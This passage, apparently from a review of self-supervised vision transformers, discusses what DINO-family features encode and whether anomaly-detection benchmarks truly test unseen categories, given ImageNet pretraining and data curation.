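Several studies have examined the features themselves instead of detection scores. Caron and colleagues showed that the class token in DINO's last layer draws mainly on the patches that belong to the object, so a map of its attention traces the object's outline. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* measures how well the attention map predicts which pixels belong to the object. The overlap between the predicted and true regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels.

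Oquab and colleagues found the directions along which DINOv2's patch features vary most. The strongest direction separates the object from its background. The next ones distinguish the object's parts, and the same part gets the same value in related pictures despite differences in pose, style and sometimes even the kind of object. Schulthess and Konukoglu found something similar in brain scans, where one cluster contained tissue along the midline and another contained the fluid-filled ventricles.

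These are some of the best signs that the features correspond to parts and objects, not just texture. A feature that has the same value for muzzles across breeds is close to what a cat detector needs. But the evidence is mostly selected pictures, and a consistent value for "muzzle" doesn't show that a detector's score depends on it.

*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two properties that can be hard to tell apart in such pictures. The first is whether a patch's appearance, such as its colour, can be recovered from its features. The second is correspondence, which is whether the same point on an object gets matching features in two views. In a medium-sized transformer, a form of Gram anchoring improved correspondence substantially and had small, mixed effects on how well appearance could be recovered. In a larger one, it made appearance easier to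 recover from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve correspondence.

A patch's representation can encode both that the patch belongs to an ear and that it is brown, so "semantic" and "low-level" aren't two ends of one scale. Changing the training can strengthen either kind of information without a matching loss in the other. But Siméoni and colleagues found that the two can also compete, at least in large models trained for a long time.

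### Had the network already seen the anomalies?

DINO's 97.1% on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how it handles a new kind of object. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which has categories for many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, as well as for airliners, container ships and frogs. When only dog features are stored, a cat counts as new even though the network saw cats in training. CSI had no such pretraining, so its 94.3%, though lower, is better evidence of how a method handles new kinds of object.

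Reiss and colleagues partly addressed this in 2022 by testing models on ten animal categories whose names don't appear in the version of ImageNet used for pretraining. DINO reached 99.3% on them and MAE 83.2%. But some of the animals do appear in that version under other names. The ten categories include duck, sheep and silverback, and ImageNet has categories for drakes, rams and gorillas.

Exposure to a category during pretraining does little to weaken the claim that self-supervision can capture semantic content. DINO was trained on photographs of cats without labels indicating which ones belonged together, yet its features group them. But these benchmarks hardly test whether a detector will detect something nobody has photographed. For many practical uses, it doesn't matter whether the object is new to the model. A factory, for example, only needs to detect that an object doesn't belong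 on its production line.

Labels may also have helped indirectly, through the choice of training images. Oquab and colleagues started from curated datasets, including ImageNet and several collections of fine-grained categories, and searched 1.2 billion web images for those most similar. According to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), roughly 100 million of the 142 million training images came from matching against ImageNet. The search used a self-supervised network and no labels, but people had chosen ImageNet's categories and pictures, so their ideas about how to categorize objects influenced what DINOv2 trained on.

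DINOv3 also relies on selected training data. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports an original pool of about 17 billion Instagram images, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports a final collection of 1.689 billion. Siméoni and colleagues also added some ImageNet images.

Oquab and colleagues write that training on uncurated images typically makes features significantly worse, which suggests that curation contributes substantially to their semantic quality. Curation may not be necessary, since Siméoni and colleagues cite later work that made further progress with larger models and no curation. Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation for the features' quality, because Oquab and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images from the training data.

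The medical results show that the features are useful on images very different from those used in pretraining. But a tumour in a scan is more like a flaw in a material than a new kind of animal, so these results don't replace a test on unseen categories. A cleaner test would remove every cat from the pretraining data, retrain the network, and check whether its features still distinguish a cat from dogs.
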